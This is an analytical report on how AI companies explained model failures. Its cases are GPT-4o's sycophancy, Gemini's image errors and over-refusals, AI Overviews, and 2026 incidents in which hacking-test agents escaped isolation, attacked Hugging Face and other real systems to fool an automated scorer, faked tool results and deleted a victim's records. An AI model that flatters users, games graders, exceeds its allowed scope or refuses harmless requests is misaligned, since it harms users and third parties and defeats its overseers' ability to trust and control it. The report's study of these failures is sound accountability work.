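None of the tests OpenAI required before releasing a model tracked sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", its Model Spec already discouraged flattery, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and that a researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models the year before.

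Some of OpenAI's expert testers also thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good results because of subjective impressions. It said it released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and called that decision "the wrong call". It also declined to blame those users, writing that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

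The decision wasn't obviously reckless. Experienced testers often dislike something about a new model's tone, and a company that held back every update for that reason would release few. But the favorable A/B results were weaker evidence than they appeared, because OpenAI had added a reward for answers that users approved of and then tested the model by measuring user approval. Good results showed that the training had worked, but not whether the answers deserved the approval. The testers were best placed to notice if they didn't, and OpenAI conceded that they had been "picking up on a blind spot".

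Readers can't tell whether the "we" who made the bad decision was a product manager, a research lead, a committee or Altman. OpenAI didn't need to name anyone, but it could have given the role of the person who approved the release and said whether anyone with the power to stop it had heard the testers' concerns.

It also admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. (Altman's post was an announcement of sorts, though it gave users no idea what to look out for.)

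### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their reporting supports OpenAI's account of the cause. Teams at the company analyzed the update and concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. The sequence of events also fits that account. Engineers had made many candidate versions, and one known internally as HH stood out in A/B testing. It became the April update despite the doubts of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone.

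The investigation helps explain why the A/B results counted for so much. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By April 2025, when Nick Turley was overseeing the update, how often people returned had become an important measure of success. Turley, who became head of ChatGPT that year, told the reporters that tracking usage had been "controversial" when OpenAI began doing so in early 2023, because researchers didn't see why it mattered.

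OpenAI had disclosed only part of this. In its general description of A/B tests, it listed "usage patterns" among the things it measured, but in explaining the launch decision, it wrote only that users seemed to like the model. A reader would probably picture people clicking a thumbs-up and wouldn't learn that the winning version also did better on a measure the business cared about. OpenAI's leaders had chosen to judge the product by how often people return long before anyone trained HH.

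Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended the measure by saying that people return when ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". People do abandon tools that don't help them, but they may also return to a chatbot because it tells them they're brilliant, and the return rate is the same in both cases. In a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI's safety researchers had found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Frequent use is therefore a poor sign of how well someone is doing, though it may not be the cause, since people who are already lonely may talk to a chatbot more.

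The return rates also complicate OpenAI's first diagnosis, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Next-day return rates are a slightly longer-term measure than button clicks, and they also favored the flattering version. Giving more weight to "long-term user satisfaction," as OpenAI promised, would help only if that measured something other than how much people enjoyed the product.

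The accounts conflict over how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the tone team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users "with over-the-top language". Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

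Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. The employees may also remember their warnings as clearer than they were, because they spoke months after everyone had learned that the testers were right. Still, releasing a model that feels slightly off is much easier to defend than releasing one that your own specialists think is flattering people. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing what the testers wrote.

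The Decoder summarizes the episode more harshly, reporting that management overrode the team because engagement metrics took priority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that performance metrics "won out over vibes", which could also be true if managers sincerely trusted their tests. The public evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley was overseeing the update, but not that he made the final decision.

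### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March, called GG internally, and told users that its responses were "more balanced". But Altman had just complained on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. They report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. That was another choice about acceptable risk, and OpenAI didn't mention it in either statement.

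GG's flattery is also evidence against the stated cause. If the thumbs ratings became a reward only with HH, they can't have made GG flatter people, just as xAI's code update in July can't have produced an antisemitic reply from the previous weekend. The simplest explanation is probably that GPT-4o had been drifting toward flattery for some time, through the millions of comparisons or in some other way, and that the April changes made it bad enough for everyone to notice. If so, OpenAI's account explains the sudden increase but not the flattery that came before it.

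OpenAI's leaders had some warning of this earlier problem. In March, Altman and others received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the *Times* that this "got it on our radar". The emails were a good reason to test the model for sycophancy before the next change to its personality, though they wouldn't prove it was sycophantic.

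The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases don't show what effect HH had, because it was the default model for only a few days and many of the conversations lasted weeks or months. If GPT-4o contributed to these crises, the versions that OpenAI kept in service probably contributed more than the one it withdrew.

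In August 2025, OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 its default model. Two months later, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The memo doesn't prove that OpenAI had gone back to rewarding flattery, since it might try to reach that goal by making ChatGPT more useful. But OpenAI still faced the pressure that had made return rates so persuasive in April.

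GPT-4o stayed available to paying customers until 13 February 2026 because many of them had protested when OpenAI first tried to remove it. OpenAI attributed the model's retirement to declining traffic. The Decoder, citing the *Journal*, reports that officials had also said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. If that's right, GPT-4o's problems went well beyond one badly weighted signal in one update.

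More evidence may emerge in court. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records, including material on sycophancy and user retention. Such records might show who approved HH and what they knew. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that eight states sued that October. They allege, though no court has established, that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in ways that encourage users to trust it.

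### A reward that produced goblins

OpenAI has since published a much better-documented case of a reward going wrong. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit of OpenAI's models, which kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Staff first measured the habit in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, and found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent, which didn't alarm them. When use of the word rose again with GPT-5.4, they checked which users were seeing it.

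ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. That is nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's system prompt called for playful language, so some whimsy was to be expected.

To find a cause in training, the researchers then compared the scores that each reward signal had given to answers to the same task, with and without creature words. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. Goblins also became more common in answers written without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in answers written with it. OpenAI's explanation is that it sometimes reuses a model's answers as training examples, so a habit that one reward encourages can spread to the whole model.

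OpenAI showed where the habit was concentrated, which reward favored it and how it spread. This type of evidence was missing in May 2025. It also makes the account of GPT-4o more believable, because it shows that a reward can change a model's manner well beyond the conversations the reward was meant for.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the earlier statement, which OpenAI wrote within a week of the rollback. Flattery is also harder to measure than mentions of goblins, which a researcher can count with a simple search, because it depends on whether the praise is deserved. OpenAI also risked little by admitting to the goblins. Its claim that it "unknowingly" rewarded mentions of the creatures is believable, but its staff knowingly rewarded a playful style without checking what else that would encourage.

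The remedy also took time. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often, so it added an instruction not to mention them to the model's prompt in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A prompt edit is a reasonable way to handle goblins, but for a habit that could hurt people, the same sequence would mean releasing a model with a known flaw and relying on an instruction to hide it.

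### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that drew pictures of people. Users were soon sharing images of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned soldier from Nazi-era Germany. Gemini also often refused to draw white people. Google paused the feature on 22 February. The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained the errors on the company's behalf in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

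Prabhakar Raghavan wrote that two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also "became way more cautious than we intended" over time, so it refused harmless requests. To judge how much his account explains, it helps to separate what Google wanted, how it tried to achieve it and how it checked the result.

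Google said openly that it wanted its pictures to show a variety of people. Raghavan gave the example that someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. Jack Krawczyk, the product lead for Gemini, had already written that Google designed its image tools "to reflect our global user base". Fortune (2024) quotes his promise that Google would keep doing this for open-ended requests.

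Google had good reasons for this aim, since earlier image generators had learned from unrepresentative pictures and usually drew chief executives as white men. Some of Google's critics objected to the aim itself, and engineering can't resolve that policy dispute. Google's leaders had adopted the aim and stood by it, so they were responsible for it whether or not it was wise.

The failure to make exceptions was one of execution, and Raghavan described it clearly. A system that varies the people in a picture of football players needs some way to recognize that the Founding Fathers were specific men. Google either didn't build such a check or built one that didn't work.

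His second cause is much vaguer. A model becomes more cautious only if somebody trains it further, changes its instructions or adjusts the software that screens requests. Raghavan didn't explain which of these had happened, or whether "over time" meant during development or in the three weeks after launch. Google clearly hadn't intended so many refusals, but his wording makes the change sound like the model's own doing.

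Raghavan was least forthcoming about testing. He promised that Google would test the feature extensively before turning it back on, but he didn't describe any tests from before the launch. Asking for a pope or a Founding Father is an ordinary request, and a tester who knew that Google had tuned the feature for diversity would have had good reason to try it. Perhaps nobody did, or perhaps somebody did and Google launched anyway. Raghavan's account fits both possibilities, which have quite different implications for who was responsible.

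Two of his other remarks were less helpful. He said Gemini was "separate from Search, our underlying AI models, and our other products", which, like xAI's later claim that MechaHitler was independent of its language model, reassures customers about everything else the company sells. He also said that "hallucinations are a known challenge with all LLMs". All large language models do sometimes make things up, but by his own account Gemini drew a varied group of Founding Fathers because Google had tuned it for variety.

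### The rewritten requests

Raghavan used the word "tuned", which usually suggests further training, but outside evidence indicates that at least part of the problem had a simpler cause, the way Gemini reworded users' requests. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* explains that the chatbot reworded the user's request and sent the new version to Imagen 2, a separate model that produced the picture. According to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database, Gemini seemed to insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" into requests. A tester quoted in Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* also observed it adding ethnicities.

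Google hadn't confirmed the instructions when Tom's Guide wrote about them, and a chatbot can make up a description of its own prompt. But such instructions would explain the pictures well. If someone asks for a painting of the Founding Fathers and the software adds "South Asian" to the request, Imagen 2 follows the modified request correctly when it paints South Asian Founding Fathers.

Rewriting requests was common and often sensible. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* notes that ChatGPT did it too, and that a chatbot that doesn't know who is asking is more likely to please people if it offers some variety. OpenAI had announced a version in 2022 that applied only when a request, such as one for a "firefighter", didn't specify race or gender.

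That condition would have protected the request for a "white veterinarian", which Raghavan mentions as one Gemini should follow. It wouldn't have been enough for historical requests like "a German soldier in 1943", which doesn't specify a race. The system has to infer from the date and the country that most such soldiers were white. So Google's mistake was a little harder to avoid than it looks, though still easy to find by testing.

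If the rewriting did cause the errors, the word "tuning" made an instruction in ordinary language sound like an obscure property of the model. Somebody at Google wrote that instruction, and others could have read it and asked how it would affect a picture of the Founding Fathers. Google could also have published it, as xAI later did with the old instructions it blamed for Grok's posts. We can't rule out that Google also trained the model for diversity, in which case Raghavan's word was accurate but incomplete.

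### What Pichai told the staff

On 27 February, four days after Raghavan's post, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent a memo to employees. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*, a report by NPR, quotes him as writing that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and that this was "completely unacceptable and we got it wrong". Raghavan had apologized that the feature "didn't work well" and called some of the pictures offensive, but hadn't used the word "bias".

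Pichai's remedies differ even more from Raghavan's. Besides more testing, he promised structural changes, new product guidelines and better launch processes. Adding forgotten exceptions to the tuning and testing again wouldn't require structural changes or new launch processes, which suggests that Pichai thought something was also wrong with how Google organized its teams and decided that a product was ready. The public statement didn't suggest this, and outsiders learned of Pichai's promises only because NPR saw the memo.

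Pichai wrote about Gemini's responses in general, though, and some of its written answers had also caused anger. In one that NPR describes, Gemini declined to say whether Stalin had done more harm than libertarians. Some of the remedies may have been meant for answers like that. A chief executive under attack also has reasons to promise sweeping action. Even so, the memo is the better guide to where responsibility lay, because managers control launch processes and product guidelines. Like OpenAI, Pichai wrote "we" and named nobody. Brookings quotes a similar admission from Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder: "We definitely messed up on the image generation."

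### Rocks and glue

Raghavan had advised people to rely on Google Search for current events and other sensitive topics. Three months later, Google added AI Overviews, which are short generated answers, to Search for everyone in the United States, and some of them recommended eating rocks or putting glue on pizza. Google's *AI Overviews*, its explanation of May 2024, blamed a "data void" for the rocks. Almost nobody had seriously discussed how many rocks to eat, so the system relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The glue came from a forum. Google also pointed to "nonsensical new searches, seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results", and to faked screenshots. Windows Central covered the explanation in *Google shifts blame for erroneous AI Overviews spectacle to a 'data void'*. That headline is partly unfair, because the cause was specific, and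 Google said only some of the screenshots were fake and admitted that other bad answers were real. But a search engine doesn't have to write an answer when good sources are scarce. Google had decided to let the feature answer such questions and to draw on satire and forums, and its remedies restricted both. It wrote that it had tested the feature extensively and found it about as accurate as its older highlighted search results, but it didn't publish the figures. It did publish a rate for answers that broke its content policies, less than one in 7 million searches, but an answer can be wrong without breaking any of them.

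## Blaming a misconfigured test or an outside contractor

By 2026, AI developers had to explain their systems' actions as well as the text they produced. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task, often working for hours without a person approving each step. Developers test how well their agents can hack before releasing them, and during several of these tests, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into real organizations' computers without permission. The companies' explanations focused on mistakes in the tests, saying that someone had mistakenly left a connection open or relied on a barrier that failed.

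In a typical test, the agent has to find hidden information, called a flag, on a simulated network. The developer usually switches off the filters that would block hacking in a public product, to measure what the model can do. That's a sound reason, but without the filters, the barriers around the test become the main protection for everyone outside it.

### OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach

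On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models had carried out the breach. The models were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill, in what OpenAI called a "highly isolated environment". They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. OpenAI wrote that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

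OpenAI published this quickly, a day after finding the connection, and was specific about the test and the type of failure. It said its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true but flattering. According to the dates in its later technical report, the team noticed something on 19 July, six days after the agents' last activity at Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's own data.

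Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and reported OpenAI's position that the models had acted without malicious intent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that OpenAI itself had no malicious intent. Both claims may be true, but an agent without malice can still do something its instructions plainly ruled out.

### The warnings before July

In a much longer technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI attributed the agents' behavior to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some of the test's tasks were impossible, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them further off course.

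The evidence about impossible tasks is good. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar behavior in training. In one exercise, an agent copied a reference program it wasn't supposed to see, and the training system scored the result as a success. This kind of cheating became more common as training went on. As with the goblins, a reward had encouraged unwanted behavior. The training rewards explain more than "hyperfocused" does, because they connect the agents' conduct to what OpenAI had taught them.

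It's harder to accept that the events were unexpected, given the sequence in OpenAI's own report:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, along with internet access that OpenAI hadn't allowed.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.
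- On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had made the service crash, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline and closed the gaps it had found.
- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed. Agents reached the public internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI wrote more gently that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It added that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the message board's significance. But responders had identified the board more than a week earlier, so either nobody told those leaders or they didn't understand what it meant.

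OpenAI attributes the June decision to on-call staff, which risks putting them in a moral crumple zone. It is vaguer about who made the more important decision to restart the tests, writing only that they "resumed". OpenAI did take care to fix the flaws it knew about before restarting. But by then it also knew that its agents would look for a way out, which fixing those flaws didn't change.

In June, staff let the run continue while they were still learning what it was doing. OpenAI's remedies suggest that it had been unclear who had the authority to stop a test. The company promised to clarify this, and staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively dismiss the alert within 30 minutes.

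OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It already had such monitoring in July, but its leadership chose to concentrate it on internal coding work. Measuring a model's hacking ability may require switching off the filters that block hacking, but developers can still monitor the model during the test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which suggests that it did not treat the breach as a rare coincidence.

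OpenAI's July statement omitted all of the earlier history. It described the test environment as highly isolated, although just over two weeks earlier OpenAI's own responders had found agents in control of a service the environment depended on. Preliminary statements leave things out, and OpenAI described the earlier events in August, first at a security conference and then in the report. Still, its staff knew about the 5 July compromise when it wrote the July statement, and a reader in July would have thought the agents had escaped without warning.

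### What METR and Redwood could check

OpenAI invited two outside groups to examine the agents' behavior: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day as OpenAI's report. It draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

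The investigators disagree with OpenAI about why the agents attacked. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so submitting the answers would have been enough. Trying to deceive an examiner is more worrying than looking up an answer, because developers rely on these tests to decide whether a model is safe to release.

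The agents' instructions also clearly limited them to using one specified weakness in the target software. Many agents recognized in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in anyway. Agents faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts, though the investigators saw only small trials of this. These findings contradict Fortune's suggestion that the AI didn't know what it was doing. However, agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings.

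The following table compares the two accounts.

| | OpenAI | METR | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' behavior | Persistence, messages from other agents, and cheating that training had rewarded | Agents knew the attack was out of scope and cooperated to fool the scorer | The transcripts, but not the account of training |
| Test environment | Impossible tasks and unknown software flaws | Impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and a shared service let them find one another | Most of the activity from 7 to 13 July |
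| Company decisions | Some early signals could have led to a faster response | Outside the agreed scope | Very little |

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators saw almost nothing from before 7 July. The agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and how OpenAI had handled the incident. OpenAI requested one of the investigation's seven questions, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehavior. That was a reasonable question, and the answer was yes, but nobody asked whether OpenAI's managers had also contributed.

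OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. It wrote that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgment calls. METR had so much data that it had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze the transcripts. The investigators checked samples by hand, but couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

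### Three clients and one contractor

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that the company's Claude models had gained access to three organizations' systems. All three cases occurred in test environments built by Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to test their models. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding" with Irregular.

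Days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar incident in Irregular's environment. A fictional target's name happened to match a real website, which the model attacked. Meta gave the same explanation for its case. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that all three developers pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular. Google confirmed a case of its own only after a press report.

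Irregular didn't dispute the cause. It told Axios that it was still investigating and appreciated Anthropic's transparency (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). In a later blog post, quoted by CyberScoop, it acknowledged that internet access had been "unintentionally" available. It stressed to Semafor that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That may reassure people who fear unstoppable AI hackers, but it also suggests that a simple check of the connection would have prevented the incidents.

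Irregular built the environments, so it bears a good part of the blame. But its clients chose it, supplied powerful models with the usual safeguards off, and knew better than anyone what those models could do. As Benoit concluded about Exxon and its captain, a company that puts someone in charge of something dangerous should bear at least part of the responsibility.

Anthropic largely accepts this. It said both companies could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs as the tests ran and read the transcripts more carefully. Anthropic also wrote the prompt, in which it told Claude there was no internet connection without having made sure, and didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. A contractor's mistake with a network setting doesn't explain either of those choices.

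Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and linked this to blameless postmortems. The "as if" means Anthropic was making a promise about repairs without admitting sole responsibility. The promise is still useful, because blaming Irregular wouldn't fix Anthropic's own checks. Anthropic later set requirements that contractors must meet before testing unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

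OpenAI was less clear about its own role. Its statement describes a misconfiguration that "allowed" the models to reach the internet but doesn't say whether OpenAI had ever inspected the setup. The company promised to review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and notification with outside testers, which one would expect a client to settle before handing over a model. Since several developers used Irregular and none caught the problem in time, trusting the contractor was probably normal practice rather than one manager's lapse.

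### What an open connection doesn't explain

A misconfiguration explains how an agent could reach a real company. It doesn't explain why the agent attacked one. In July, Anthropic bridged the gap with a claim about what Claude believed: having read that it had no internet access, Claude took everything it found to be part of the exercise. On this basis, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and an alignment failure is one in which the model's own tendencies are at fault.)

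Some evidence in the same post weighed against this explanation. In all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the system it was attacking was real, but it never stopped because of this. Anthropic was more reassured by its newest model, which did stop when it reached the same conclusion, and wrote that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

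In September, Anthropic withdrew the main claim. It wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". After a closer study, it identified two faults in the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. When its researchers restarted the newest model from points in the record, the model usually continued the attack, so its good behavior in July may have been luck. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked, which the July account didn't mention.

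This correction is evidence of Anthropic's candor, though it also suggests that the company's first statement was inconsistent. The July explanation was convenient, since customers would worry less about a badly connected test than about a reckless model. But Anthropic had published it within a week of finding the incidents and included the facts that made it doubtful. The September version is more credible partly because the company had little to gain from it.

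The strongest evidence about the model's own conduct comes from a case in which nobody had misconfigured the connection. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. Claude Mythos 5 then tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. In November, *Alignment investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated could explain the attempted attack.

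They took Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work and added statements that the maintainer was a real person and had no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the attack. When asked, the model said more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, once the summary had about four of these statements. But in the simulation, it still attacked in every trial with 16 statements. When the summary also contained an explicit order not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

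If a false belief fully explained the behavior, correcting the belief should have changed the behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the results as support for "motivated reasoning", in which the model finds excuses for what it is already doing. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because his project contained a file meant for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such files too. Several other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

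One reason for caution is that these experiments were simulations, so a model that suspected it was in one would have been right. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 stopped in its own incident when researchers supplied unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. AISI has an interest in the answer, too, because it ran the test that went wrong. It hadn't told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, which it acknowledged may have contributed. In this report, its investigators address only the model's behavior, though they add that better barriers are essential.

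These findings also weaken OpenAI's account of its own incident with Irregular. OpenAI wrote that the model had mistaken a real website for part of the simulation, which might be correct, but it cited no experiment that would show whether the mistake was real or merely convenient. Anthropic made the same claim about its own models and had to retract it.

### How long the companies took

A truthful explanation can still come too late to help the people affected, who may need to change passwords or warn their own users. A developer may be slow to discover what its agents did, and then slow to tell anyone.

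| Case | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When those affected learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the breach it had detected itself; it learned of OpenAI's likely role on 20 July |
| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July | From 27 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By the September report |
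| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September |

Anthropic was slow to discover its incidents. The oldest went unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI's agents had caused a scandal. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case. Anthropic found it while gathering material for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. However, it began notifying people within three days of identifying the first three incidents. The two organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

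The Medicare case is different because OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had accessed the portal, which belongs to Australia's public health insurance system, but took at least ten days to tell the Australian government. On 28 July, it had written of other affected services that it would "continue to notify service owners directly". OpenAI was reviewing an enormous number of records and may have needed time to understand what the agent had done, but it could have given a preliminary warning first, as it had with Hugging Face on the day it found the link. In October, OpenAI conceded that its response had been "not good enough".

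When a company confirms an incident only after reporters have found it, as Google did, outsiders can't tell whether it was about to disclose the incident or had decided not to. The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly meets this request. It runs for eight weeks with an option to extend, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. Investigators with similar access at OpenAI could have asked who approved the restart on 7 July.

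## When the written rules are part of the cause

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face disobeyed clear instructions. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project in a test whose organizers hadn't told it how it could use the internet. When Grok copied the tone of hateful threads in July 2025, it was following an instruction that xAI had written.

A model can break a sound rule, act where the rules are silent or conflict, or do what a bad rule allowed. The invented cooking assistant could have approved the beans in any of these ways:

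| Relation to the written rules | The cooking company's specification | Remedy | Who mainly has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model broke a sound rule | Forbids calling spoiled food safe | Better training, and a test that can stop a release | The heads of training and testing, and whoever approved the release |
| The rules were silent or conflicting | Tells the assistant to respect users' choices and to prevent harm, without ranking the two | Write the missing rule or decide which one wins | The authors of the specification, and whoever set their deadline |
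| The model did what a bad rule allowed | Allows the assistant to agree that any home-canned food is safe | Change the rule and retrain any model that learned from it | Whoever approved the rule |

If a rule is bad, training the model to follow it more closely will produce more of the bad answers. Tests can also miss the problem, because a developer that checks its model only against its own specification will pass a model that obeys a bad rule.

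### OpenAI's rule against flattery

In its longer statement on GPT-4o, OpenAI said that its Model Spec "explicitly discourages" sycophancy. That claim is accurate, and it places the episode in the first row of the table. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version published on 11 April, two weeks before the company finished releasing the flattering update, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". It states that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". When people ask for criticism of their work, the assistant should act as a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

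In one of the rule's examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about a late-night McDonald's meal in a hotel room. Both the acceptable and unacceptable answers praise the poem, but only the acceptable one mentions that it doesn't follow the traditional syllable pattern. In another example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, and OpenAI counts it as a violation to assure him that she will.

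OpenAI also ranks its rules. Neither users nor outside developers can override a platform-level rule, whereas a guideline no longer applies if the context merely suggests that the user wants something else. The rule against sycophancy has user-level rank, between these two. A user can switch it off by explicitly asking for flattery, but the model isn't supposed to drop it just because someone seems to enjoy praise. By that standard, the April model clearly broke the rule.

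The ranking also gives system prompts platform-level authority, so a line that OpenAI's staff add there can outrank a published rule. Anyone who wants to know which rules apply to a model therefore needs to see both the system prompt and the published rules.

Near the start of the April version, OpenAI admitted that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Readers could therefore tell that a published rule described OpenAI's goal and didn't guarantee how ChatGPT would behave.

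### A rule without a test

A written rule affects a model only if staff turn it into training examples, reward signals or tests. OpenAI wrote that it considers agreement with the Model Spec when it chooses reward signals, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. The closest thing to a check came from expert testers, whom OpenAI described as having "internalized the Model Spec". They were uneasy about the model, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

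OpenAI said it already had extensive tests for other parts of the document, covering privacy, disallowed content and whether models gave priority to the right instructions. So, in effect, only some of the company's rules could stop a release, and the rule against flattery wasn't one of them. This was a leadership choice, even if nobody made it deliberately.

OpenAI could have built a test from the text of the rule, which said that the facts in an answer shouldn't change with how a user phrases the question. A tester can ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion attached, and count how often the facts change. A tester could also count how often the model fails to mention the haiku's missing syllables. These tests wouldn't have caught everything that went wrong in April, such as how the model encouraged people's anger, but failing results would have given the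 uneasy testers numbers to cite.

In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that it starts with the principles in the Model Spec and teaches its models "how to apply these principles" partly through users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings are a reasonable way to learn which explanations people find clear, but they work badly for teaching a model not to seek users' approval, because they measure that approval.

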